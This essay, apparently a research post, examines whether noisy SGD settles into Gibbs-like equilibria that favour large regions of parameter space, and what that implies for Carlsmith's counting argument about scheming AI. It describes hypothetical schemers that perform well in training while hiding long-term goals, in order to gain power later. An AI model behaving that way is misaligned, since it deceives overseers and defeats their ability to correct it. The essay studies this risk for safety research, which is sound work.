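# Does long, noisy training drift toward the largest regions of parameter space, and would that favor particular goals?

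## What is the claim, and what would it imply about an AI's goals?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, changes a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Each step uses a small random sample of the training data, so every change is partly random. Physics has a well-developed theory of things that slide downhill while random forces jostle them, such as a particle in a warm fluid. The particle spends most of its time in places that are low or roomy, and after long enough its starting point makes no difference. The claim is that long, noisy training of a neural network works the same way. If so, among networks that perform equally well, training would mostly end at whichever kind takes up the most room in the space of possible networks.

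The claim matters to AI safety researchers because a system that shares its developers' aims can score the same in training as one that behaves well while waiting for a chance to pursue different aims. When the scores are the same, something else must determine which system training produces, and one candidate is how much of parameter space each kind of system occupies.

### Parameters, loss and noise

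A network turns an input into an output by a long series of simple arithmetical operations, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A list of a million numbers is also a point in a space of a million dimensions, so each possible setting of the network is one point in *parameter space*. The *loss* is a single number for how badly the network does on its training data at a given setting. It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape over parameter space. (For systems that learn from rewards, read low loss as high reward. This glosses over how reinforcement learning computes its updates, but the argument does not turn on it.)

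The gradient is the slope of that landscape at the network's current position. An exact slope would take every training example, so SGD draws a random *batch* of examples, estimates the slope from those, and steps downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × estimated gradient

The *learning rate* sets the length of the step. *Gradient noise* is the difference between the slope estimated from the batch and the true average slope. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) rewrite the step as a move down the true slope plus a random error. They then approximate the sequence of steps by a smooth random process. The learning rate and batch size affect that process only through the ratio of learning rate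 to batch size, so doubling both leaves the process unchanged.

Suppose such a process runs for a very long time. The network never settles at one point, since the kicks keep coming, but the probability of finding it in any given part of parameter space may settle. A *stationary distribution* is a set of such probabilities that further training steps leave unchanged. In the simplest case the kicks are equally strong in all directions and at all points. The stationary distribution is then the one physicists call the *Gibbs distribution*: the probability density at a point is proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss there and T is the *temperature*, the strength of the noise relative to the loss. Temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. (Jastrzębski and colleagues carry an extra factor of two in the exponent, which is a matter of how one defines T.)

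The simple case is restrictive. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Chaudhari and Soatto that the loss itself appears in the exponent if and only if the noise is the same in every direction. Otherwise, another function replaces it.

The formula exp(−L/T) has no term for volume, so two points with the same loss have the same density, whatever surrounds them. Volume matters when we add up the density over a region. *Parameter volume* is the share of parameter space that a set of networks occupies. Because the space is infinite, we have to state a measure, which sets how much weight each part of the space gets. A common choice is the distribution of a network's random starting values. The Gibbs formula above uses ordinary volume, the many-dimensional version of cubic meters.

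### Two regions

If the loss has the same constant value throughout two regions of parameter space, A and B, the factor exp(−L/T) cancels and only their volumes matter. If A has three times the volume of B, the network spends 75% of its time in A and 25% in B. Equivalently, of many separate training runs that have reached equilibrium, three quarters are in A at any given moment.

If the loss in A is instead 0.01 higher than in B, and T is 0.001, a point in A has exp(−0.01/0.001) = exp(−10), or about 0.000045, times the density of a point in B. Multiplying by three for the volume gives odds of about 0.00014 to 1 in A's favor. A loss difference that would be hard to see on a training curve therefore far outweighs A's threefold advantage in volume. At T = 0.01, ten times higher, the odds are about 1.1 to 1.

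When two regions have the same loss, their volumes determine which is more likely, but a loss difference outweighs volume once it is large compared with T. More exactly, a region with R times the volume of another can have up to T × ln R more loss before it becomes the less likely of the two. For R = 3 and T = 0.001, that is only about 0.0011. But a factor of three is small for a space with so many dimensions. A region 1% wider than another along each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume, which would nearly cancel the factor of exp(−10) in the example. Small differences in width multiply across dimensions, which is why people take volume seriously as an influence on training.

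Jastrzębski and colleagues derive the same structure for two valleys in the loss. The ratio of the valleys' probabilities is a width term times an exponential of the loss gap over the temperature, and the width term depends on how sharply the loss curves at the bottom of each valley. If two equally deep valleys differ only in that one curves nine times as sharply along a single direction, the gentler one is three times as probable. The derivation assumes uniform noise, a vanishingly small ratio of learning rate to batch size, and exponentially long training, which they call too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training.

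In one of their experiments, they trained small four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, at learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. The higher the ratio of learning rate to batch size, the flatter the loss around the point where training stopped. This is what we would expect from the two-valley formula, but it is weak evidence that training reached equilibrium, since noise might shake a network out of narrow valleys long before then.

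### Four kinds of model with the same marks

Linking regions of parameter space to goals requires an account of which goals could earn equal reward. The most careful account is in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks how likely an advanced AI is to perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. He assumes that the AI is goal-directed, meaning that it makes and carries out plans toward some objective. He then sorts the models that training might produce by their reasons for doing well.

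His running example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the period over which training actually pushes the model to do well. A *training saint* has the goal the developers reward, which is getting gold coins during the episode. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* has learned a similar goal, such as getting gold things in general. Because coins were the only gold things in training, the mistake never reduced its reward. Where gold cupcakes are easy to reach, it goes for the cupcakes. Neither model's goal is the reward process itself.

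A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* values reward itself, and collects coins because they bring reward. A *schemer* also aims at reward, which Carlsmith calls playing the training game, but only as a means. Its goal extends past the end of the episode (paperclips over all time, in the usual toy case), and it does well now so that it or other AIs will have power later. Under Carlsmith's definitions, a model that wants reward over all time and games its training now to gain power later is a schemer, not a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because the reward it wants extends past the episode.

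A schemer in this sense must meet demanding conditions. It must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It must also care about what happens after the episode, and conclude that scoring well in training is the best way to get what it cares about. For a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human level and trained with standard methods, Carlsmith puts the probability that it performs well substantially for such reasons at about 25%. He describes this number as a gut estimate. He also expects real models to mix these motives, and treats the pure types as a simplification.

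### The counting argument

Carlsmith traces much of the case for expecting schemers to what he calls the counting argument. Carlsmith sets it out roughly as follows.

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward: gold coins on the episode, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that scheming really is a good strategy for such goals. Paperclips will do, and so will staples or happiness.
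3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not accept the step from the third line to the fourth as it stands. He calls the version that takes it directly the *strict* counting argument. Its most natural reading is that SGD is equally likely to land on any individual model, so the larger class gets most of the probability. He sees no good reason to think SGD works like that, because the classes differ in ways that might affect which one training produces. He compares the problem to guessing where a man named Bob went out to eat. Bob's neighborhood may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio is a poor guide to where he went. Someone who does not know Bob's taste might do better to spread the probability over cuisines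 than over restaurants.

Carlsmith says he is persuaded more by a version he calls *hazy*, though he concedes that it is unprincipled and informal. In this version, it seems that a model could end up a schemer in many ways and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. The number of goals that lead to scheming still matters. A model could in principle game its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but this isn't a serious worry, since only a very particular goal leads there. The number of such goals no longer converts into a probability, however.

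His biggest worry about arguments of this kind is that they ignore the power of selection. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories produce cars. In his example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal. If a step of gradient descent can halve the remaining goals, then a preference for the non-schemer equivalent to 100 extra steps is enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run has far more than 100 steps.

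The Gibbs picture would change both sides of this sum. To begin with, it replaces the count with something definite. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite and calls for a measure more than a count, and parameter volume is one such measure. It need not agree with the count. A thousand schemer-like goals that each fill one unit of volume lose, ten to one, to a single non-schemer goal that fills ten thousand. (Whether one should count the functions that networks compute or the parameters that compute them is itself in dispute.)

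Suppose the larger class has 2^100 times the volume of the smaller one. At equilibrium, that advantage offsets an extra loss of T × ln(2^100), or about 69 times the temperature T, which is 0.069 at T = 0.001. Once the distribution is stationary, another million training steps won't select any further against the larger class, but lowering the temperature will.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between two views of how SGD selects for properties such as simplicity. Either they count only so far as they help a model earn reward, or they are extra criteria that apply even between models with equal reward. Volume in the Gibbs picture is an extra criterion. Carlsmith reports a suggestion from Evan Hubinger, who had earlier made the case for schemers, that maximizing reward with the extra criteria held fixed is equivalent to maximizing the extra criteria with reward held fixed, given the right constants.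 Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the distinction unimportant. In a true Gibbs equilibrium, though, the constant is the temperature, which is the rate at which training trades off loss against the logarithm of volume.

### Why equilibration matters

The counting argument compares finished models without considering how SGD reaches them. SGD has to build a network through small changes, each starting from the last. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which plausibly never reaches some perfectly good designs because no sequence of workable intermediate steps leads to them. If training is like that, the number of schemers, or their volume, may be irrelevant, and the relevant questions would be which goal appears first and whether it persists. Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming often assume that a schemer arises fairly early and then stops further training from changing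 its goals.

*Mixing time* is the number of training steps after which the distribution of the parameters no longer depends noticeably on where training began. For a run much longer than that, the early history is irrelevant, and we can compare possible finished models as if training could jump straight to any of them. Two runs with different random seeds would still be separate draws from the same distribution, so they could easily end up with different goals.

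Early training would then fail to lock in a model's goals, good or bad. One of Carlsmith's more hopeful proposals depends on early goals lasting. It would use adversarial training (episodes built to expose and penalize bad goals) to shape a model's goals before the model understands its situation well enough to fake good ones. Under full equilibration, the goals instilled this way would last only if later training kept reinforcing them or if they happened to occupy a large volume of parameter space.

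A model's goals might keep changing even after its behavior is optimal. Carlsmith examines the opposing hypothesis that a schemer's goals "crystallize" once it starts playing the training game. The reasoning is that the model is already trying to get reward, so changing its goals could not improve its score, and gradient descent can improve only its skills. He raises several doubts, one of which he credits to Katja Grace. If a wide variety of long-term goals lead to the same highly rewarded behavior, a model could switch from wanting paperclips to wanting staples without losing reward. The content of its goals therefore seems free to drift within the range of goals that motivate scheming.

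The crystallization argument concerns the average slope, but noise can move parameters even where that slope is zero, provided that some noise remains there. Equilibration is a much stronger claim than floating. A floating goal might wander among its near neighbors for the rest of training. At equilibrium, the network has in effect sampled every region, with odds that depend on loss and volume, so it could end up in another model class as well as with a different schemer-like goal, such as staples. Carlsmith allows that SGD might turn a schemer into a training saint or a reward seeker in the same way, though he thinks a change from one schemer-like goal to another would be especially easy.

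This creates a problem for the counting argument. The usual reason for a model to scheme is to protect its goals from modification, so that a later, more powerful system will still pursue them. If good behavior doesn't protect them, a model that knows this loses that motive. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning loops: the staple maximizer would also see no reason to play along, so it wouldn't get high reward and training wouldn't favor it as a replacement, in which case the paperclip maximizer might as well play along. He doesn't try to resolve this, but he guesses that a paperclip maximizer that knew training would turn it into a staple maximizer would not play the training game. So equilibration would supply the step that the strict counting argument lacks, but it would also cast doubt on the premise that most long-term goals make scheming worthwhile. There are possible replies, such as that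 models with different goals might agree to share whatever power any of them gets, but they require more assumptions than the plain counting argument does.

### What has to be true

For long training to favor particular goals through equilibrium, four things have to hold, and each could fail while the others stood.

1. Training has a Gibbs-like equilibrium. For a fixed task, learning rate and batch size there must be a stationary distribution that does not depend on the starting point, and loss and volume must set its odds. If the noise has a shape of its own, training might forget its starting point perfectly well and still favor something other than volume.

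2. Training reaches it. An equilibrium that takes longer than any feasible run to arrive has no bearing on actual models. Mixing requires the network to cross every important *barrier*, meaning the rise in loss between one low-loss region and another, and to cross often enough for the odds to even out.

3. Volume differs between goals. Networks that earn equal reward for different reasons must occupy different amounts of parameter space. If they occupy about the same, the goal may drift, but it drifts in no particular direction.

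4. The difference favors some identifiable kind of goal. It could be large and still run across Carlsmith's categories, for instance by favoring whatever goals a network can most cheaply build from concepts it already has, whether or not they lead to scheming. One argument holds that schemers gain here because they have so many goals to choose from that some of them are bound to be simple.

Even if every step of the argument held, it would establish only a tendency among models with nearly equal loss. Carlsmith suspects that schemers perform worse because they have to work out that they should scheme and keep checking whether the moment to defect has come. At a temperature of 0.001, a loss 0.01 higher was enough to outweigh a threefold advantage in volume, but it would not outweigh a 2^100-fold advantage.

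Volume could also matter even if training never reaches equilibrium. Carlsmith describes papers by Chris Mingard and collaborators on the hypothesis that SGD behaves roughly like repeatedly drawing randomly initialized networks until one performs as well on the training data as the trained network does. Such sampling favors the kinds of networks that take up more of the distribution of starting values, and it doesn't require noise or long training. Mingard and his collaborators suggest that it is a decent approximation to SGD in at least some settings. Carlsmith takes their results as weak evidence that the step-by-step path of training matters less than one would think, but guesses that it still matters.

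## When does noisy gradient descent settle into a Gibbs distribution?

SGD settles into a Gibbs distribution if its gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, its learning rate is small, and it runs for long enough. The proof takes a few lines of calculus. Theorems also exist for other kinds of noise and for landscapes with many valleys, but they are too coarse to show whether a larger region gets more probability than a smaller one with the same loss.

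### The ideal case

Write θ for the list of parameters and η for the learning rate. One step of SGD is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ) + ηξ

where ∇L is the true average slope and ξ is the gradient noise. Suppose that ξ averages to zero, that its values at different steps are independent, and that it has variance σ² along every direction, wherever the network happens to be.

Now treat the steps as snapshots of a continuous motion in which each step takes η units of time. The slope moves the parameters at a rate of −∇L per unit of time. Each kick has variance η²σ², there are 1/η kicks per unit of time, and the variances of independent kicks add, so the noise contributes variance ησ² per unit of time. A motion with this drift and this noise obeys the *Langevin equation*:

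dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ησ²) dW

Here dW is random noise with variance 1 per unit of time in each direction. Halving η cuts the variance of each step's noise to a quarter but doubles the number of steps per unit of time, so the total variance per unit of time halves.

A single run follows an unpredictable path, but the density of a very large number of independent runs changes predictably. Let p(θ, t) be that density. The slope carries runs downhill, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to sparse ones, as ink spreads in water. The net flow of runs is

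J = −p∇L − (ησ²/2)∇p

The density at a point rises when more runs flow in than out, which gives the *Fokker–Planck equation*:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J = ∇·(p∇L) + (ησ²/2)∇²p

A stationary distribution makes the right-hand side zero. The simplest way to get this is to have no flow anywhere, so that the downhill drift and the outward spreading cancel at every point. Setting J = 0 and dividing by p gives

∇(ln p) = −(2/(ησ²)) ∇L

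and integrating both sides gives

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2L(θ)/(ησ²))

This is the Gibbs distribution with temperature T = ησ²/2. If the noise from a single example has variance s² and a batch holds S examples, then σ² = s²/S and T = ηs²/(2S). Jastrzębski and colleagues define T as ηs²/S and write exp(−L/(2T)), but their own Langevin equation leads to exp(−2L/T). This error makes the effective temperature four times too high, though it does not affect their argument about wide and narrow valleys.

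Zero flow is a stronger condition than stationarity, since runs can circulate without changing the density anywhere. The zero-flow solution exists here because ∇L divided by a constant is still a gradient. When the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the corresponding vector is generally not the gradient of any function. The runs then circulate forever, and the stationary density is no longer a simple function of the loss.

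The derivation used all of the following assumptions:

1. The noise averages to zero and is independent from step to step. (Going through a shuffled dataset without repeats breaks this slightly.)
2. The noise has the same variance in every direction and at every point.
3. The noise is Gaussian, or so many small kicks add up that their sum is.
4. The learning rate is small enough for continuous motion to stand in for separate steps.
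5. The loss, learning rate and batch size stay fixed throughout.
6. The loss rises fast enough far from the origin that exp(−L/T) has a finite total. A penalty on large parameters ensures this.
7. The run lasts long enough for the density to stop changing.

For one parameter in a valley L = aθ²/2, the Gibbs formula is accurate only when ηa is small, so a sharper valley requires a smaller learning rate η. The formula gives the parameter a variance of ησ²/(2a), while the true variance for discrete steps is ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)). The true variance is about 5% higher than the Gibbs value at ηa = 0.1 and twice as high at ηa = 1. When ηa is 2 or more, the steps overshoot too far for a stationary distribution to exist.

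### Adding the noise on purpose

One way to meet the noise assumption is to add the noise deliberately. Welling and Teh (2011) did this for Bayesian statistics in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a distribution over parameters that expresses what is plausible before seeing any data. Reweighting the prior by how well each parameter setting predicts the data gives the *posterior*. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−C), where C is the loss summed over all the training examples plus a penalty from the prior. The posterior is therefore a Gibbs distribution with C as the loss and a temperature of 1.

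Their algorithm takes an ordinary SGD step of size ε/2 on C, then adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to every parameter. With these values, the calculation above gives exp(−C), as required. The batch noise remains, with variance (ε/2)²V, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate. That is εV/4 times the variance of the added noise. This ratio vanishes as the steps shrink, so the shape of the batch noise stops mattering.

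Reducing the learning rate in plain SGD lowers the temperature, because the noise in each step shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. In Welling and Teh's method, the added noise shrinks only with the square root of the step size, which keeps the temperature at 1 as the steps get smaller.

Welling and Teh give what they call an intuitive argument that the parameters converge to samples from the posterior if the step sizes shrink toward zero but add up to infinity. They tried the method on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two separate peaks. With a batch size of one and 10,000 passes through the data (a million steps), the samples reproduced both peaks accurately. They acknowledge the disadvantage that exploration slows as the steps shrink.

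If the steps stop shrinking, some of the batch noise remains. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyzed this effect near a quadratic minimum and found that the samples spread too widely, by an amount that grows with the step size.

### Inside one valley

The main subject of that paper is SGD without any added noise. Mandt and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian and roughly constant near a minimum, that continuous motion is a good approximation, and that the loss there is quadratic and curves upward in every direction. They don't require the noise to be equally strong in all directions. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centered on the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

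AΣ + ΣA = (η/S) BBᵀ

where A is the matrix of curvatures (the *Hessian*) and BBᵀ is the covariance of the noise from a single example. The left side describes how hard the slope pulls the parameters back toward the center, and the right side how hard the noise drives them out.

When the noise lines up with the valley's axes, the equation splits into one formula per direction: the parameters' variance along a direction with curvature a and noise variance b is ηb/(2Sa). In a valley with curvature 1 along one axis and 9 along the other, uniform noise makes the parameters' variance along the sharp axis a ninth of that along the gentle one, as the Gibbs formula requires. If the noise variance is instead nine times larger along the sharp axis, the parameters' variance is the same along both. The distribution is still Gaussian, but it isn't the Gibbs distribution for this loss, because points with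 equal loss no longer have equal density.

Mandt and colleagues compared their formula with SGD on a linear regression that predicts wine quality, and the covariances matched closely. They also derived the constant learning rate that brings SGD nearest to the posterior, η = 2(S/N)·D/Tr(BBᵀ), where N is the number of training examples, D is the number of parameters, and Tr(BBᵀ) is the total noise variance over all directions. For uniform noise, this rate sets T to 1/N, the correct value, because a temperature of 1 for the summed loss is 1/N for the average loss. For other noise, multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of the inverse noise covariance recovers the posterior exactly, but this is impractical for large models because the matrix has D² entries. Momentum, a common variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one, changes the scale of Σ but not its shape.

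Mandt and colleagues justify the quadratic assumption by pointing out that the time a noisy process takes to leave a valley is typically exponential in the height of the barrier, so SGD can stay in one valley for very long. Their formula therefore describes the equilibrium within a valley that SGD has already found, and does not predict which valley that will be.

The Gaussian shape also depends on the quadratic assumption. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) covers convex losses whose minimum may be flatter than a quadratic. As the step size goes to zero, the rescaled distribution around such a minimum approaches a different limit, the stationary distribution of another stochastic differential equation.

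### How a posterior sampler chooses between valleys

We can return to uniform noise to consider the choice between valleys. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider a process that samples from a posterior proportional to exp(−C). The probability of finding it in a given valley is proportional to the integral of exp(−C) over the region that drains into that valley. The same integral over all of parameter space is proportional to the model's *evidence*, which is the probability the model gives to the training data, averaged over the prior. Smith and Le split this total into one share per valley and conclude that the sampler picks each minimum in proportion to its share of the evidence.

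If we approximate the valley as quadratic, its evidence is roughly

exp(−C₀) × √[(λ/λ₁)(λ/λ₂) … (λ/λ_D)]

where C₀ is the value of C at the bottom, the λᵢ are the curvatures along the valley's axes, and λ sets how tightly the prior holds the parameters near zero. The second part is the *Occam factor*. Smith and Le describe it as the fraction of the prior's parameter space that is consistent with the data. It is parameter volume in almost the sense that the counting argument needs, with the prior as the measure.

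Suppose one valley is four times as sharp as another along each of 100 directions. Its Occam factor is smaller by a factor of √(4¹⁰⁰), or 2¹⁰⁰, so its C₀ must be lower by 100 × ln 2, about 69, to compensate. C sums the loss over every training example, so with a million examples an average loss lower by 0.00007 is enough. At the temperature used in Bayesian inference, volume can therefore outweigh only very small differences in average loss when the dataset is large. SGD may run at a much higher temperature, in which case volume would matter more.

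Rescaling the parameters can make a valley look sharper without changing what the network computes. This changes a measure based on curvature alone but not the evidence, because the prior has to be rescaled along with the parameters and the two effects cancel. Smith and Le also warn that neural networks have many equivalent minima, since exchanging two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and that a proper calculation has to account for all of them.

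All of this is exact for an ideal sampler. Smith and Le apply it to SGD by analogy. They say that SGD would follow the Langevin equation if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space, but that real batch noise isn't. The assumption that the noise is Gaussian held up better in a brief check. For one parameter of a small, untrained network, single-example gradients formed two peaks, but averages over batches of 30 formed a single, slightly skewed peak.

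Smith and Le also trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was best at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls how noise affects training. It bears only indirectly on which valley training ends up in, because they measured accuracy and could not compute the Bayesian evidence for a deep network.

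### The long run, in discrete steps

None of these results closes a gap in the Langevin derivation. As η shrinks, the continuous equation tracks SGD more closely over any fixed stretch of time, but it also takes exponentially longer to reach equilibrium. Over so long a period, small errors can accumulate to any size. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, point out this problem and avoid it by analyzing the discrete steps directly.

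The analysis uses the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probability of very unlikely events. Each path through parameter space is assigned a number, called its action, which is larger when the noise needed to push the network along that path is less probable. Following the slope downhill has zero action. For uniform Gaussian noise, going back up the same path has an action of 2/σ² times the rise in loss.

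Azizian and colleagues then group the points where the slope is zero into connected sets, such as valley floors, mountain passes and peaks, and find the easiest path from each set to each other one. If that path has difficulty B, a network near the first set goes on to the second with a probability of roughly exp(−B/η). Finally, they assign each set an *energy*. They choose one outgoing move from every other set so that following the moves from any starting set leads to the set in question. The energy is the smallest total difficulty of any such choice of moves. A set has low energy if it is easy to reach from everywhere else, compared with the other sets.

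In an example with σ² = 1, valley A has a loss of 0, valley B has a loss of 0.1, and the pass between them has a loss of 1. The action is 2 for climbing out of A, 1.8 for climbing out of B, and 0 for descending from the pass. The energy of A is the action of getting there from B, 1.8, and the energy of B is the action of getting there from A, 2. The odds in favor of A are about exp(0.2/η), which is 7 to 1 at η = 0.1 and around 500 million to 1 at η = 0.01. Raising the pass would increase both energies equally and leave the odds unchanged. The Gibbs formula gives the same odds when the two valleys have equal widths.

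The paper's four theorems describe any stationary distribution of SGD once η is small enough. First, the probability of being near each connected set is proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is the set's energy, up to a small error in E. Second, for every pass or peak, SGD visits some valley floor exponentially more often. Third, the probability of being away from all of the connected sets is exponentially small in 1/η. Fourth, nearly all the probability collects around the set or sets with the lowest energy.

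For uniform Gaussian noise, the energy is 2L/σ² plus a constant, which matches the Gibbs exponent. (The theorems require bounded noise, so they cover Gaussian noise only if its extreme values are cut off.) The theorems apply to every stationary distribution, so if there were several, they would all have these same exponential odds.

The assumptions are broad but do exclude some cases. The loss must be smooth, rise to infinity far from the origin and have only finitely many connected sets of points where the slope is zero. A set may be large, so a whole valley floor of equally good networks counts as one. Extreme noise must be rare, and far from the origin the slope must be strong compared with the noise. There must also be a path of finite action between any two sets. Most importantly, the noise must act in every direction at every point.

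Ordinary batch noise can violate that last condition. The noise is a combination of the differences between each example's gradient and the average gradient. With N examples, those differences span at most N − 1 directions, so a network with more parameters than training examples gets no noise in the remaining directions. Mandt and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in their analysis and suggested adding a very small amount of uniform noise to remove it.

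The learning rate must also stay constant. Azizian and colleagues note that when it shrinks to zero, SGD converges to a set that depends strongly on where it started, and they know of no result that gives the probability of reaching each set. The theory therefore applies poorly to training schedules that lower the learning rate toward the end, unless the network equilibrated while the rate was still high.

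### The lowest energy need not be the lowest loss

In the example with two valleys, SGD favored A because A was deeper and the noise was the same everywhere. Now suppose the noise variance is 1 in valley A and 0.5 in valley B. The effective barrier out of A is still 2, but the one out of B is now 2 × 0.9/0.5 = 3.6. The energy of B is then 2 and the energy of A is 3.6. At η = 0.1, SGD is eventually exp(16), or about 9 million, times as likely to be in B as in A. B has the higher loss, but its weaker noise rarely pushes the network out.

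Azizian and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If the noise around some minimum is weak enough compared with the noise elsewhere, that minimum has the lowest energy even if deeper ones exist. Loss and volume then no longer trade off at a fixed rate, as they do in a Gibbs distribution, because the noise also affects the energy.

They also analyze a noise model, based on measurements of deep networks, in which the noise near a minimum is proportional to the loss and weaker along flatter directions. In this model, a minimum's flatness matters more than its depth. Flat minima are favored because the noise there is weak and escape is difficult. The calculation does not involve the volume of the minimum, so the result only resembles a preference for volume.

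### Regions with equal energy

The counting argument for scheming compares models that earn the same reward, so the important case is a tie. Azizian and colleagues' first theorem has little to offer there. In symbols, it states that for two sets with energies E₁ and E₂ and probabilities P₁ and P₂,

|η ln(P₁/P₂) + E₁ − E₂| ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that one can choose as small as one likes, provided that η is then small enough. If the energies are equal, the theorem only confines P₁/P₂ to the range between exp(−δ/η) and exp(δ/η). With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, either set could be 22,000 times as probable as the other. Choosing a smaller δ doesn't help, because any fixed ratio R between the two probabilities contributes only η ln R, which disappears as η goes to zero. The fourth theorem is no more informative, since it gives the probability of all the lowest-energy sets together.

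Under uniform noise, the theorems cannot rank the valleys in the paper's own test case. Azizian and colleagues illustrate their results on the Himmelblau function, (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)², a standard test surface with four valleys, four passes and a peak. They plotted the density of 1,000 samples of SGD, run for 20,000 steps at η = 0.01, and overlaid the theoretical prediction. All four valleys have a minimum loss of exactly zero, so they have equal energies when the noise is uniform.

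The Gibbs distribution specifies how probability is divided among the valleys. At low temperature, each valley's share is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant of its Hessian, which measures the valley's width. The shares are 34% for the valley at (3, 2), 28% for the one at (3.58, −1.85), 22% for the one at (−2.81, 3.13) and 16% for the one at (−3.78, −3.28), so the widest valley is about twice as likely as the narrowest. These shares are for much smaller steps than those in the test. At η = 0.01, the learning rate times the curvature reaches about 1.3 in the narrowest valley, and the Gibbs formula is already far off at that value. The theorems are compatible with these shares, but also with 25% each and many other divisions.

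The volume effect they leave out can be large. Compare a valley L = θ²/2 with a flatter one, L = θ⁴/4. Under the Gibbs distribution, the flatter valley is about 10 times as probable at T = 0.0001 and about 100 times as probable at T = 0.00000001. Its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls toward zero. The two valleys still have the same energy, because energy differences reflect only probability ratios that grow exponentially in 1/T, and this ratio grows more slowly. Some later work rules such cases out by assumption. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) builds on the same theory but assumes that the energy has finitely many isolated lowest points, each with nonzero curvature in every direction. A network whose best settings form a continuous family does not meet this assumption.

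The first theorem is also limited to comparing separate sets. If a training saint and a schemer lie on the same connected valley floor, the theorem gives the probability of the whole floor but not how SGD divides its time along it.

Finally, the theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while η goes to zero, and in that limit any difference in energy eventually outweighs any difference in volume. Large networks may be far from that limit. In the Gibbs formula at T = 0.001, a region 1% wider than another along each of a million directions can have a loss nearly 10 higher and still be as probable. The theorems apply once η is "sufficiently small", with no threshold given, so they don't settle whether energy or volume would matter more for a network of that size trained at a realistic learning rate.

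## How does the noise of real training change the outcome?

Real gradient noise varies across parameter space, is far stronger in some directions than in others, and can vanish once a network fits its data. Any of these properties can change which networks SGD favors among those with equal loss. In small examples we can calculate the effect exactly, and it is sometimes strong enough to make the smaller of two regions more probable.

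### Noise that varies from place to place

Take a single parameter θ on a perfectly flat loss, so that only noise moves it, and let the kicks add a variance of 2D(θ) per unit of time. SGD computes the batch gradient at the current parameters and then takes the step, so the strength of a kick depends on where the step starts. Mathematicians call this the *Itô* convention. Under it, the Fokker–Planck equation becomes

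∂p/∂t = ∂²(Dp)/∂θ²

With no flow anywhere, the product Dp is the same at every point, so the stationary density is proportional to 1/D(θ).

Suppose region A has width 1 and D = 1, while region B has width 3 and D = 10. Each region's weight is its width divided by D, so A's weight is 1 and B's is 0.3. A therefore has 1/1.3, or 77%, of the probability, and B has 23%. If the noise were uniform, B would have 75%. The parameter takes large steps in B and soon leaves, but it takes small steps in A and stays longer. B would have to be ten times as wide as A to be equally probable.

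The result depends on the convention. If the strength of a kick depended equally on the noise at the start and end of the step (the Stratonovich convention), the density would be proportional to 1/√D and A would hold 51%. If it depended only on the noise at the end, B would again hold 75%. The Itô convention is right for SGD because each step uses only the gradient at its starting point.

With many parameters, the result depends on how the noise varies. If it is equally strong in all directions at any given point, the density is still proportional to 1/D, however many dimensions there are. Ten times the noise variance then reduces a region's density by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the 21,000-fold volume advantage of a region 1% wider along each of 1,000 directions. But if each parameter has its own noise, whose strength depends only on that parameter's value, the factors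 of 1/D multiply across dimensions, just as widths do. In that case, 1% more noise variance along each of the 1,000 directions cancels the wider region's volume advantage.

On a loss that isn't flat, setting the flow to zero gives

p(θ) ∝ (1/D(θ)) × exp(−∫ L′(θ)/D(θ) dθ)

The effect of each stretch of slope now depends on the local temperature. This is why SGD could settle in the higher of the two valleys in the earlier example, where the valleys had different noise.

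### Noise that is stronger in some directions

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured the noise in small image classifiers by computing the covariance of the gradients from different examples. The covariance was distinguishable from zero in between 0.3% and 2% of all directions, and the noise strength varied enormously even among those.

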